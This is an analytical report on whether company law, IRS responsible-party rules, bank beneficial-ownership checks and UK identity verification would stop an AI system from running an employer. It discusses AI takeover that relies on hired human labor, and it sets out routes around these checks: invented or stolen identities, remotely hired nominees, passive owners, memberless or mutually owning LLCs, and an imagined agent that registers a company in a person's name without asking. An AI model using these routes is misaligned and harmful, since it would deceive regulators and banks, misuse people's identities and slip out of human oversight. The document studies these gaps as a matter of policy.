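# Company registration, beneficial ownership and bank identity checks as barriers to an employer run by AI

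## What does a business need before it can employ anyone?

Before its first payday, a business that wants staff normally registers as a company, obtains a tax number, opens a bank account and enrolls for payroll taxes. Through company registration, beneficial ownership rules and bank identity checks, governments and banks ask the business to name the people behind it. Governments created these steps to collect tax, settle debts and catch money launderers, and assumed that a human would be in charge. An AI-run employer, meaning a business in which an AI system makes the decisions, including whom to hire, does not fit that assumption.

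An AI system with the money to hire ten people for a small warehouse would still need a company or a person to stand in for it, and probably both. A human employer would not strictly need a company, since the US tax authority, the IRS, assigns business tax numbers to sole proprietors as well as to corporations. But an AI system has no legal name of its own to trade under. Andres Knobel, who researches company ownership at the Tax Justice Network, points out in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that people get an official name and address from civil registries and companies get theirs from commercial ones, while AI agents have no formal way to acquire them.

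The question matters for AI risk because an AI system without capable robots needs people to do physical work. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists human labor among the things that an AI system seeking power against its designers' intentions might try to use, and argues that how easily it could do so matters. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many humans that would take. Cotra suggests it might take a thousand or a few thousand unskilled workers, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee first says tens of millions, then declines to settle on an order of magnitude.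 These are guesses made in conversation, but somebody would have to recruit and pay even the smaller workforce. AI already depends on human workers in this way on a very small scale. An AI agent running a San Francisco shop hired two full-time workers because robotics "isn't quite there yet", as its maker, Andon Labs, told Blooloop. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer.

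Lawful employment also creates records that an investigator can follow. Even an employer with ten workers reports its name and tax number to state and federal agencies several times a year.

### From the company filing to the first payday

This section follows the order of steps in the United States. A company is an organization that the law treats as a person separate from its owners, able to own property, sign contracts and owe debts. To create one, the founder files a public document with a state office, usually the Secretary of State, and often pays a formation agent (a firm that sets up companies for customers) to do it. Many small businesses choose the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and are normally not liable for its debts.

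Other countries have similar steps but use different forms. Knobel notes that Britain's Form IN01 requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, and in most countries a founder can be either a human or another company. EU law requires member states to offer remote incorporation for at least their private limited companies, and in Estonia the process can take less than two hours.

The US filing also names a registered agent, a person or firm in the place of registration that receives legal papers for the company. This gives courts and creditors a way to reach the company. The agent has no part in running it.

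The business next needs an Employer Identification Number (EIN), a federal tax number. An old guide from the US Small Business Administration, *Hire Your First Employee*, lists it as the first of eight steps toward a first hire, and a business still cannot add anyone to a payroll without it. The applicant must name a "responsible party", which the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines as someone who owns or effectively controls the business and directly or indirectly manages its funds and assets. Except for government bodies, this must be a person, not an entity. An earlier IRS rule change also stopped companies from using their own EINs to obtain more, so a chain of companies cannot take the place of a person at this step. The requirement is looser for foreigners. IRS staff guidance from March 2026 confirms that a foreign individual can be the responsible party without a US taxpayer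 number, which leaves the agency with less information to check the name against.

A nominee is a person who appears as director or owner but acts on another's instructions. Nominees are lawful in many settings. The IRS accepts that a nominee may have handled the state filing, but does not let one apply for the EIN. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with legal authority to bind the entity must sign the application.

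A business faces harder questions when it opens a bank account. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks and some other firms to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the identity checks required by these laws, including checks on the people behind a company. For US banks, the main rule on checking those people is the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published in 2016. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains that the bank collects the name, date of birth, address and government identification number of each of the company's beneficial owners, then verifies their identities.

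Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reports that the administration has eliminated most US reporting of beneficial owners to the government, but that banks must still check who owns a company. Since February 2026, a bank need only do this when the company opens its first account there, unless doubts arise later or the bank's own risk procedures require another check. In November FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the rule, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, as the bank regulator FDIC (2026) noted in a statement welcoming it.

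Once it has a tax number and a bank account, the business can register as an employer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce tells new employers to register for state unemployment insurance, and the bank Chase tells its business customers to register with the state labor department for a payroll tax account. Most employers also need workers' compensation insurance.

When hiring, the employer must verify the worker's identity instead of having its own checked, and must report each new hire to the state. Northwest Registered Agent's *Federal Requirements For Hiring Employees* lists what the report contains: the company's name, address and EIN, and the name, address, Social Security number and date of hire of the worker, who is the only person it identifies.

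Once a business starts paying wages, it files payroll tax reports with the authorities quarterly or annually. An older SBA payroll guide tells employers to keep each worker's tax withholding form for three years after the worker leaves, along with annual wage statements and the date and amount of every tax deposit.

| Step | Who asks for a name, and whose | Verified or declared | When |
|---|---|---|---|
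| Company filing | State registry: the person filing and, in some states, owners or managers | Usually declared | At formation, then in any periodic reports |
| Registered agent | State registry: the agent, which may be a firm | Usually declared | At formation and when the agent changes |
| Tax number | IRS: one human responsible party | Name normally comes with a taxpayer number that the agency can compare with records; control is declared | On application; changes within 60 days |
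| Bank account | Bank: every individual with 25% or more, plus one person in control | Identity verified; ownership and control declared | At the first account, then on doubt or according to risk |
| Payroll registration | State tax and labor agencies: the business, usually with a contact person | Mostly declared | Around the time of the first hire |
| Hiring | Employer: the worker | Worker's identity verified | At each hire |
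| Paying wages | Tax agencies: the business and its workers | Declared in returns | Quarterly or annually |

In this ordinary sequence, only the bank has a clear duty to verify the people behind the company, and it verifies only part of the information it records.

### Checking who someone is and checking who decides

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The shareholder on the register may instead be another company. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects countries to give their authorities adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about beneficial owners (*Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons*, 2023).

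The US bank rule, in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, defines a beneficial owner by two tests. The ownership test covers each individual who directly or indirectly holds 25% or more of the equity. Indirect stakes are added together. In an example from FinCEN, a woman who holds 20% of a company through one intermediary and 16⅔% through another counts as the owner of 36⅔%. The control test covers a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company. The bank must record this person even if nobody holds 25%, and at most four people can hold 25% each, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners under the rule.

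A bank officer can verify the identity of a company's managing member by checking whether their passport is genuine and whether its details match other records. But no document establishes whether that person makes any decisions at the company, because that depends on what happens inside the business from week to week.

Under the rule, the bank must verify the identity of each person the company names, but it may take the company's word that these people are its beneficial owners, provided it knows of nothing that would reasonably call that into question. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016) already allowed this, and FinCEN's 2026 guidance still does, adding that a bank need not independently investigate the ownership structure. The individual who opens the account certifies the names to the best of their knowledge, and need not be one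 of the owners. FinCEN says that a company must name its ultimate owners and not "nominees" or "straw men", but it makes the company responsible for doing so.

This design is defensible because a bank that opens thousands of business accounts cannot audit the management of each one. The bank must also understand the purpose of the customer relationship and watch for suspicious transactions, so unusual activity can lead it to check again who is behind an account. But when the account is opened, the bank mostly trusts what the customer says about who controls the business.

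An AI-run employer may have no true answer to the control test. FinCEN expects the named person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization is run and has access to information about its daily operations. In a business that an AI system really directs, perhaps nobody fits that description in practice. But a human with the title of managing member matches one of the rule's examples, and the rule defines the role by responsibility rather than by decisions actually taken. A bank would probably accept the name in good faith.

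### Four ways for the human to be missing

The human principal of a business is the person it acts for and who actually directs it. An AI-run employer has no such person, but its paperwork can look quite different depending on who, if anyone, is named as the principal. Four cases need to be considered separately, because which one applies is probably the biggest factor in how much the checks would slow an AI system.

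In the simplest case, no human is involved. The company's owners are other companies, or its filings name nobody. Knobel calls these "humanless companies" and suspects that some may already exist unnoticed, though he gives no example. He also describes a circular structure that predates AI, in which two companies own each other. A humanless company might get through registration in some places. In the United States, if it answers honestly, it should be unable to get a tax number or a bank account, since both require an individual.

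An invented identity, or one stolen from a person who knows nothing about the company, gets around that requirement. Knobel describes both methods and is most concerned about them where company formation and account opening happen entirely online. Identity checks are designed to catch such cases, but how often they succeed varies a great deal between a registry that files whatever it receives and a bank that compares documents with other records.

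Knobel suggests that an AI agent could remotely hire a nominee to open a company in person. Even a perfect identity check would pass this person, because the passport and face would be genuine and only the claim that they own or control the business would be false. Some nominees would know roughly what they had agreed to, while others might believe they had an ordinary client or job. That affects who is to blame and who might go to the police, but a bank sees the same documents either way.

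The remaining case is the passive owner, who is real and identifiable but does not direct the business. Someone founds a company, hands its decisions to an AI system, and eventually does little more than check the balance. The company's records may contain no false statements. The IRS does not count someone as a responsible party if they fund an entity, or are entitled to its property, but have no authority to control it. That exclusion typically doesn't cover passive owners, because they keep their authority even after they stop using it.

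It is not always clear which of these cases applies. Knobel imagines a person who asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test its design by selling shoes and sets up a company to do so, though the person never chose to have a business. If the agent registers the company under that person's name without asking, it has used a stolen identity. If the person then finds out and lets the business run, they become a passive owner, and the company's filings need not change.

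## Does company law require a human being?

Many countries require a company to have at least one human director. US law is looser, and legal scholars have disagreed for more than a decade about whether an American LLC can continue after the last human leaves it.

Both sides in this dispute accept that software, unlike humans and companies, is not a legal person. The law treats it as property. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) starts from the premise that autonomous systems have no legal personhood under current law. The proposal is that software could direct a company, which is already a legal person, and so exercise the company's rights.

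### The LLC without members

Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, first suggested that an LLC with no members would suit software that runs itself. The idea relies on the operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how an LLC makes its decisions. US law lets the founders of an LLC write almost anything they like into it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the argument in four steps:

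1. A person (the founder) forms an LLC in the ordinary way and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment that belongs with it, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If this works, the company can still buy a house or sign a contract, and the operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The state can still regulate the company, and people it harms can sue it. The software does not need to be very intelligent, although Bayern notes that it should at least be able to hire a lawyer, since a company that never answers a lawsuit loses by default.

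The first and third steps are routine. Lawyers once regarded even the one-member company as a dubious loophole, but it is now common. One objection to the second step is that an agreement to follow an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that businesses already let software determine their obligations. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he describes a colleague whose pay rise was to be set by a bulk computer process. The new figure was legally binding even though possibly no one knew it.

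The real disagreement is over the fourth step, because LLC statutes have rules for what happens when the last member leaves.

### How long can an LLC go without a member?

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014). The Utah Legislature's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) and the Florida Senate's *Events causing dissolution* (2023) repeat its rule on missing members almost word for word. Under this rule, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members unless the people entitled to most of its payouts agree to admit a new member and someone joins. On a plain reading, Bayern's LLC would dissolve after 90 days.

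Bayern answers that the 90-day limit is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement does not replace it. The uniform act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not on the list. The drafters' official comment also describes the dissolution section as default rules, except for the parts on dissolution by courts and state agencies. This is a strong reading of the text, but it depends on each state having kept the list as the drafters wrote it, and nothing in the 90-day clause itself suggests that a founder can choose another period.

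New York's statute does let the operating agreement set how long an LLC can go without members. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* quotes the wording, "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the agreement provides. The surrounding words are less helpful to the argument. An LLC without members dissolves by default in New York, and the 180 days belong to an exception. In the New York State Senate's official text, that exception ends with a backdating to the moment the last member left. This makes most sense if the period is time for bringing in a successor, whose membership then leaves no gap. A founder could perhaps write in fifty years, but a court could reasonably ask whether a company that is never meant to admit anyone is using the exception at all.

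Virginia's law suits Bayern's argument better. It expressly allows an LLC to be formed without members, and it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. Lawyers use rules like this to form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a customer wants one. Bayern concedes that a memberless company awaiting a customer differs from one that is doing business.

### Would a court call the result absurd?

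The lawyer Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". LLC statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company. The broader argument is that courts sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when the result would be absurd, and legislatures that gave business owners flexible contracts were surely not trying to hand companies over to software.

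Bayern has the stronger argument about the definitions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for an LLC that has temporarily lost all its members. The uniform act defines a "member-managed" company as one that is not manager-managed, so the term does not prove that members must exist. These points establish only that an LLC can be without members for a while, not that it can stay that way forever.

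Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by asking how the question would reach a judge. Suppose an LLC directed by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors find out that a robot makes the owner's decisions. It is hard to see what they could sue for. If a court undid the purchase, it is unclear whether the seller would get the house back and also keep the money. An online business run the same way might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected, and undoing them would hurt innocent customers. Bayern would accept a non-literal reading that avoided real harm, but thinks a court would need to identify the harm first.

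Nobody has lost anything in the house example, which makes it an easier case than an employer would be. Workers with unpaid wages would have an obvious claim, but they probably wouldn't want to prove that the company was void, because the company owes them the money. They might want to if doing so let them reach the founder's own assets. A state government would have more reason to seek dissolution, and Bayern accepts that a state could bring such a case. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes a different remedy for AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. Property law could award the system to whoever first takes control of it, and the government could pay a bounty if nobody wanted it.

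Losing in court would not end the company immediately either. As Bayern points out, dissolution starts a period called winding up, in which the company can still sell property and bring lawsuits. This can take years, but the company is supposed to be closing its affairs, so it would have trouble explaining why it was hiring staff.

### Companies that own and manage each other

Bayern also offers a version that avoids the question of whether an LLC can have no members. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has one member, as the statutes seem to require, and that member is the other company. This is a software-directed form of the circular ownership that Knobel describes.

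In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes questionable but accepts the arrangement using a pair of LLCs. LoPucki thinks this arrangement is probably possible in all or nearly all US states. A single permissive state might be enough, because usually only the law of the state that chartered a company governs its internal management, wherever the company operates.

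LoPucki then extends the argument to corporations, which Bayern had ruled out because corporation statutes call for a board of human directors. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki found similar flexibility in the Model Business Corporation Act, which lets shareholders agree to do without a board, and in partnership statutes, which let companies be partners.

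The BA 230 charter is good evidence that the filing process did not stop such a company. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is valid, because a filing office does not rule on every clause of a certificate by accepting it. The company also had a human founder, LoPucki, so the charter does not show that software could have started the process.

For many purposes, these legal workarounds are unnecessary. Bayern observes that one cooperative human member could let the software decide, and everyone agrees that an LLC may have a single member. The member is again a passive owner, and Bayern considers the arrangement fragile because that person could rewrite the operating agreement at any time or keep the profits. An agreement can reduce that risk by making changes very hard to approve. Bayern's most extreme example is an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, mostly strangers to each other,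 where every decision needs the approval of 990 of them, so the human owners could hardly ever direct the company.

Bayern and LoPucki disagree about how much more dangerous a company with no humans is than one whose human owner does nothing. Bayern thinks the difference is small, because a willing collaborator already gives software nearly the same abilities. LoPucki argues that the state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure, but neither works on software. Software can also copy itself into new companies much faster than a human can recruit partners. LoPucki adds that a company gives software a lawful identity, while a fake human identity requires fraud and can always be discovered.

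LoPucki is right that deterrence matters, but an owner who has stopped following the business provides little of it. The owner may be useful to an AI-run employer mainly as someone it can truthfully name on tax and bank forms.

### Human directors in other countries

LoPucki also examined company forms in eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, so Bayern's LLC without members would fail in each. All eight also allowed those members to be other companies. Most required a human somewhere in the structure, but what that human had to do varied widely.

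As LoPucki described UK law in 2018, a company needed at least one director who was a natural person (a human being). The other directors could be companies, and LoPucki argues that they could outvote the human, so a company could follow the rule without giving the human any real power. British law also requires disclosure of any "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. Software is not a person, so an AI system that instructed the board might fall outside this definition, though the definition might cover a company acting on the system's behalf.

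Germany required every director of its standard private company, the GmbH, to be a human with full legal capacity. Shareholders who knowingly or through gross negligence let someone ineligible run the company must compensate it for the resulting damage. The wording again refers to a person, and it is unclear whether it covers owners who hand management to software. Swiss law went further by giving the managing directors of an LLC a duty of overall management that they cannot delegate. A Swiss director who merely carried out an AI system's instructions would breach that duty.

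These rules make a fully humanless company unlawful and give investigators someone to question. They do much less to ensure that the human makes decisions. LoPucki notes that shareholders commonly dominate directors whom they can remove at will, even though directors almost everywhere must act in the company's interest. Records from four tax havens listed two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each, which is more than anyone could direct in any ordinary sense.

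A rule requiring a human director therefore means that an AI-run employer must find a person for the role and risk that person talking, resigning or asking questions. The rule prevents a company from having no humans at all, but it doesn't prevent the use of a nominee director or a passive owner.

### State laws against AI personhood

*Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) takes up Bayern's and LoPucki's arguments from the perspective of AI safety. Yampolskiy thought that barring AI systems from becoming legal entities might be desirable but was unlikely to happen, because many jurisdictions would have to rewrite their company law. Some US states have since passed laws on AI personhood, but without rewriting their company law.

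In July 2022, Idaho enacted the first state law denying legal personhood to AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025). Utah adopted its own in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and features of the natural environment. In Utah, Representative Brooks argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator who supported Idaho's law, told Kalantry that personhood for AI could give machines the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts.

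Because companies are not human either, both legislatures had to make an exception for them. Idaho's law preserves the personhood of corporations and other legal entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Utah's wording also leaves companies as legal persons.

Because of that exception, a ban on AI personhood may not apply to an ordinary company that software directs. When such a company signs a lease or hires a worker, the company is the legal person in the transaction. The AI system has no rights of its own, and Bayern's argument does not require it to have any. Utah's code now contains both the ban and the uniform act's 90-day rule, but the 90-day rule is the more direct obstacle to an LLC without members.

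The bans could still have some effect in court. A judge in Idaho or Utah inclined to call Bayern's result absurd could cite the ban as evidence of what the legislature wanted. An opponent could also argue that Idaho's exception doesn't cover an LLC with no members, because although the state clearly recognized LLCs before 2022, it never recognized memberless ones. Neither argument would help much against a company with one inattentive human owner.

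A legislature that wanted to stop AI-run companies would have to regulate who may direct a company, as the German and Swiss rules do. California has instead addressed liability for harm. Kalantry reports that defendants in civil cases there can no longer argue that an AI system acted autonomously. This makes it harder for a business to blame its software but does not require a human to run the business.

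### Delaware's "human touches"

Whether an AI system could found a company is a separate question from whether it could go on running one. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, discussed this at a meeting of the state's AI commission in 2025. Patibanda-Sanchez thought that AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC because of various "human touches" in the state's corporate governance policies. The Secretary also asked whether the state should allow it, and said that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer". The commission approved plans for a controlled testing program for AI agents, starting with corporate governance. New company forms have since been proposed in both Delaware and Argentina.

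The remark suggests that an AI system acting alone would have trouble forming its first company, at least in Delaware. This is consistent with LoPucki's experiment and Bayern's four steps, which both begin with a human founder. But Bayern has also compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who already has it can pass on. Since a company can form other companies, one cooperative human founder might be enough for a whole group of them.

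Legislatures have loosened these rules as well as tightened them. Bayern points to a Vermont statute that lets an LLC arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", and other states have passed laws for DAOs, organizations governed through software on a blockchain. Because some state laws expressly allow software in management, it is hard to argue that American company law is hostile to it.

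Under settled law, an AI system is not a legal person, and Kalantry found no court that had treated one as such. It is also settled that a company can own or manage another company in the United States, and that a human can be the only member of an LLC and leave its decisions to software. No court appears to have decided whether an operating agreement can keep an LLC alive indefinitely with no members, or whether two LLCs that own each other remain valid when software directs both. Bayern believes the technique already works but allows that "in law, everything is subject to dispute". An AI-run employer that relied on either arrangement would risk losing its property and contracts if the first court to consider it ruled against it. Having a passive human owner would avoid that risk, but the employer would then depend on someone who could take the company back.

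## What is checked when a company is formed?

A US state will usually register a company without confirming that anyone named in its papers exists. The United Kingdom did much the same until November 2025, when it began requiring company directors to prove their identity. Formation agents could check their customers too, but when researchers posed as customers and asked for an anonymous company, many agents offered to form one without seeing any identification.

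### What a registry does with a filing

Ohio's procedure is fairly typical of US states. The founder of an LLC files a short document giving the company's name and its statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent. The agent has to accept the appointment, and an authorized representative of the company signs. The Secretary of State's office checks that the document is complete, the name is available and the fee has been paid. The founder does not have to list the owners. Topograph's *PINK Panda AI Credit Intelligence LLC* identifies one Ohio company by its name, legal form, status, reference numbers and registration date.

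Many states base their corporation statutes on the Model Business Corporation Act, which describes the filing office's duty as "ministerial". An official who receives a complete form has to file it, and filing it creates no presumption that its contents are true. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman concluded in *Global Shell Games* (2012) that company registries mostly serve as archives. They knew of only one, in Jersey, that held information on beneficial owners. Limited checking suits a registry's main job, which is to tell the public that a company exists and where to send it legal papers.

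British companies have to disclose more names, but for years the registry, Companies House, did not ask for proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) cites register entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Companies House has since gained powers to question and reject information, and now requires identity checks on directors and on the people who control a company.

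| Information | Ohio LLC | UK company since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Checked against the register | Checked against the register |
| Address for legal papers | Accepted as written, with the agent's consent | Accepted as written, but open to challenge |
| Directors or managers | Not required | Identity verified before the company is formed |
| Owners and controllers | Not required | Named by the company; identity verified within 14 days |

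### What agents must know about their customers

A registered agent mainly needs to know where to forward a company's legal papers. Delaware's LLC statute also requires each company to give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. This requirement may be one of the "human touches" the state's Secretary of State had in mind. But the company can designate anyone as the contact, including someone who doesn't own or run it.

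Formation agents can find out more about who is behind a company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) expects countries to make them identify their customers, much as banks do. Findley and colleagues argued in 2012 that this was the only realistic way to find out who owns a shell company, because police powers mostly stop at the border, registries did not hold the information, and investigators cannot get a name from an agent who never collected it. One agent told the researchers, "no information is taken, so none can be given". Yet many countries, including the United States, did not license or regulate formation agents at the time. In Britain, formation agents have to follow anti-money-laundering rules, and those that register with Companies House as authorised providers can carry out its identity checks.

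Online filing has made forming a company quick and fairly cheap. In 2012, setting up a shell company took a few hours to a few days and cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. One US firm told researchers that placing an order should take only ten minutes.

AI agents can now do most of the remaining work. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, published by Meow, a company that sells banking services to AI agents, describes how Anthropic's Claude filed the papers for a Delaware LLC and then applied for its EIN. After giving the initial instructions, the founder only had to complete an identity check by Plaid, a financial technology company, using a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible. Delaware doesn't require an identity check to form an LLC, so this one came from the private firms involved.

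### The Global Shell Games experiment

Around 2010 and 2011, Findley and colleagues tested whether formation agents follow the FATF standard by writing to them as 21 invented consultants. They approached 3,773 firms in 182 countries a total of 7,466 times. They found the firms through Google searches because nobody keeps a full list. Almost half of the firms were in the United States, and some were law firms that form companies as a sideline.

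In every email, a consultant wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Most versions also asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers varied the customer and assigned the versions to firms at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the email and not the firm. The low-risk customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and advised on government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the low-risk customer and added a sentence that mentioned the FATF rules, threatened penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

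A reply met the standard if the agent asked for a notarized or certified copy of a government photo identity document. In 48% of all replies, the agent neither met the standard nor refused the business, and in 22% of all replies, the agent asked for no identification. The breakdown that Findley and colleagues later published implies that about a quarter of replies met the standard and slightly more than a quarter were refusals.

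Most emails received no reply. If agents had ignored them because the customers looked suspicious, the system would be working better than these figures suggest. To test this, the researchers sent the firms that hadn't replied a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not answer that either, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence.

The researchers summarized the results as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. A higher number means agents were more careful.

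| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorist financing risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions the FATF rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties (from the FATF abroad, the IRS in the US) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers to pay extra | 16.6 | Not tested |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to the number of anonymous offers. Agents outside the US sample were less likely to ask the corruption-risk customer for certified documents than the low-risk one. The terrorism profile made anonymous offers rarer. Telling agents about the rules had no clear effect, which suggests that ignorance was not the problem, but US firms were more careful when the email mentioned the IRS. When the customer offered extra money, fewer agents offered a company without identification, though the difference was not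 statistically significant, but the share asking for certified documents also fell, from 18.9% to 14.2%.

The ranking of countries surprised the researchers most. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven to be offered an anonymous company, compared with 12 in a developing country and 8 in a rich one. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas were among the strictest, while Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for notarized documents. Of the US firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

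Cost cannot explain much of this, since agents in poor countries did better than those in rich ones. A more likely explanation is that wealthy governments had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their rules without tightening their own. Several countries that regulated formation agents had near-perfect records in the experiment, but written rules alone were not enough. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a further article from the project, compared the behavior of 1,639 firms with the grades that the FATF had given their countries' laws. The grade for making company owners traceable explained less than 4% of the variation between firms, and the grades for customer identification explained almost none.

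The researchers never bought a company, and some agents might have asked for documents before completing a sale. A smaller test suggests that not all would have. Good Authority recounts how an NPR journalist set up two companies in 2012, one in Belize and one in Delaware. The firm that sold the Belize company applied the identity rule, but the firm that sold the Delaware company asked no questions.

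The 21 consultants did not exist and communicated only by email, and an AI system running an employer could invent a human principal in the same way. Having to make a dozen approaches would deter a person more than it would deter software. But a company obtained this way would have no tax number or bank account, so it could not yet pay anyone.

The project's second round, in 2020 and 2021, showed no clear improvement in agents' checks after a decade of new rules. Findley and colleagues report that 10% of about 5,400 approaches led to an offer that required no identification, up from 8.7% in the first round. The share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. But refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, which may mean that some agents had become more cautious. The two rounds also covered different sets of firms, and the researchers call their comparison tentative, so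 these figures are weak evidence that checks had become worse.

### Identity verification in the UK

The UK has since moved the identity check to the registry. Since November 18, 2025, nobody can form a British company until its directors have verified their identity, and new directors must do the same before joining an existing company. Controllers, called "people with significant control" in British law, have 14 days to verify theirs after the company is formed or reports them. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a controller may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way.

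Existing directors had to verify their identity when their company next filed its confirmation statement, a yearly filing of company details. This spread the checks over the twelve months to November 17, 2026. People can verify online for free through the government's One Login service, or use an authorised provider.

According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), around 90% of live companies had complied with identity verification after a year. The checks covered more than 12 million appointments and led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) reports that by November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route toward compliance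 or enforcement. Companies House expects every company to be in one of these two groups by the end of March 2027.

Enforcement has been light so far. Companies House starts with reminders, then moves to financial penalties, prosecutions and referrals that can end in disqualification. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the agency's first convictions, in September, when a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307 plus costs. One of them had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. Even small fines give human directors a reason to care who else sits on the board.

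Britain's identity check is a much bigger obstacle to an AI-run employer than an Ohio filing. British law already required at least one human director, so every new company now starts with at least one person whose identity someone has checked. The check should stop an invented director, but a nominee or passive owner would still pass. It is still unclear how reliably it stops a good forgery, because the published figures count completed verifications, not false identities that passed.

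### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a company that provides legal entities, bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank wrote on X that Aineko LLC had been registered in Ohio and that Manfred had acted without any direct instruction. ClawBank says Manfred also obtained an EIN. Unchained's summary of a CoinDesk report on the announcement also lists a federally insured bank account and a wallet.

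Nearly everything known about how independently Manfred acted comes from ClawBank. Its founder, Justice Conder, said in an emailed statement to CoinDesk, quoted by Claw Times, that Manfred was the first AI agent to have "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the autonomy as the developers' claim, which seems right.

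Accounts conflict about which human, if any, was formally responsible for the company. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents. But it also notes that the tax and bank steps both require a named person, and concludes that either ClawBank named a human, such as Conder, or the tax form contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor", but shows no document and says elsewhere that the process required no human signature. Ohio does not require a guarantor to form an LLC.

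None of these accounts reproduces the Ohio filing or the tax application, so they don't show whose name is on either. The Ohio filing should have a representative's signature, but the signer could work for a formation agent. The tax application would be more informative, but the IRS keeps such applications confidential.

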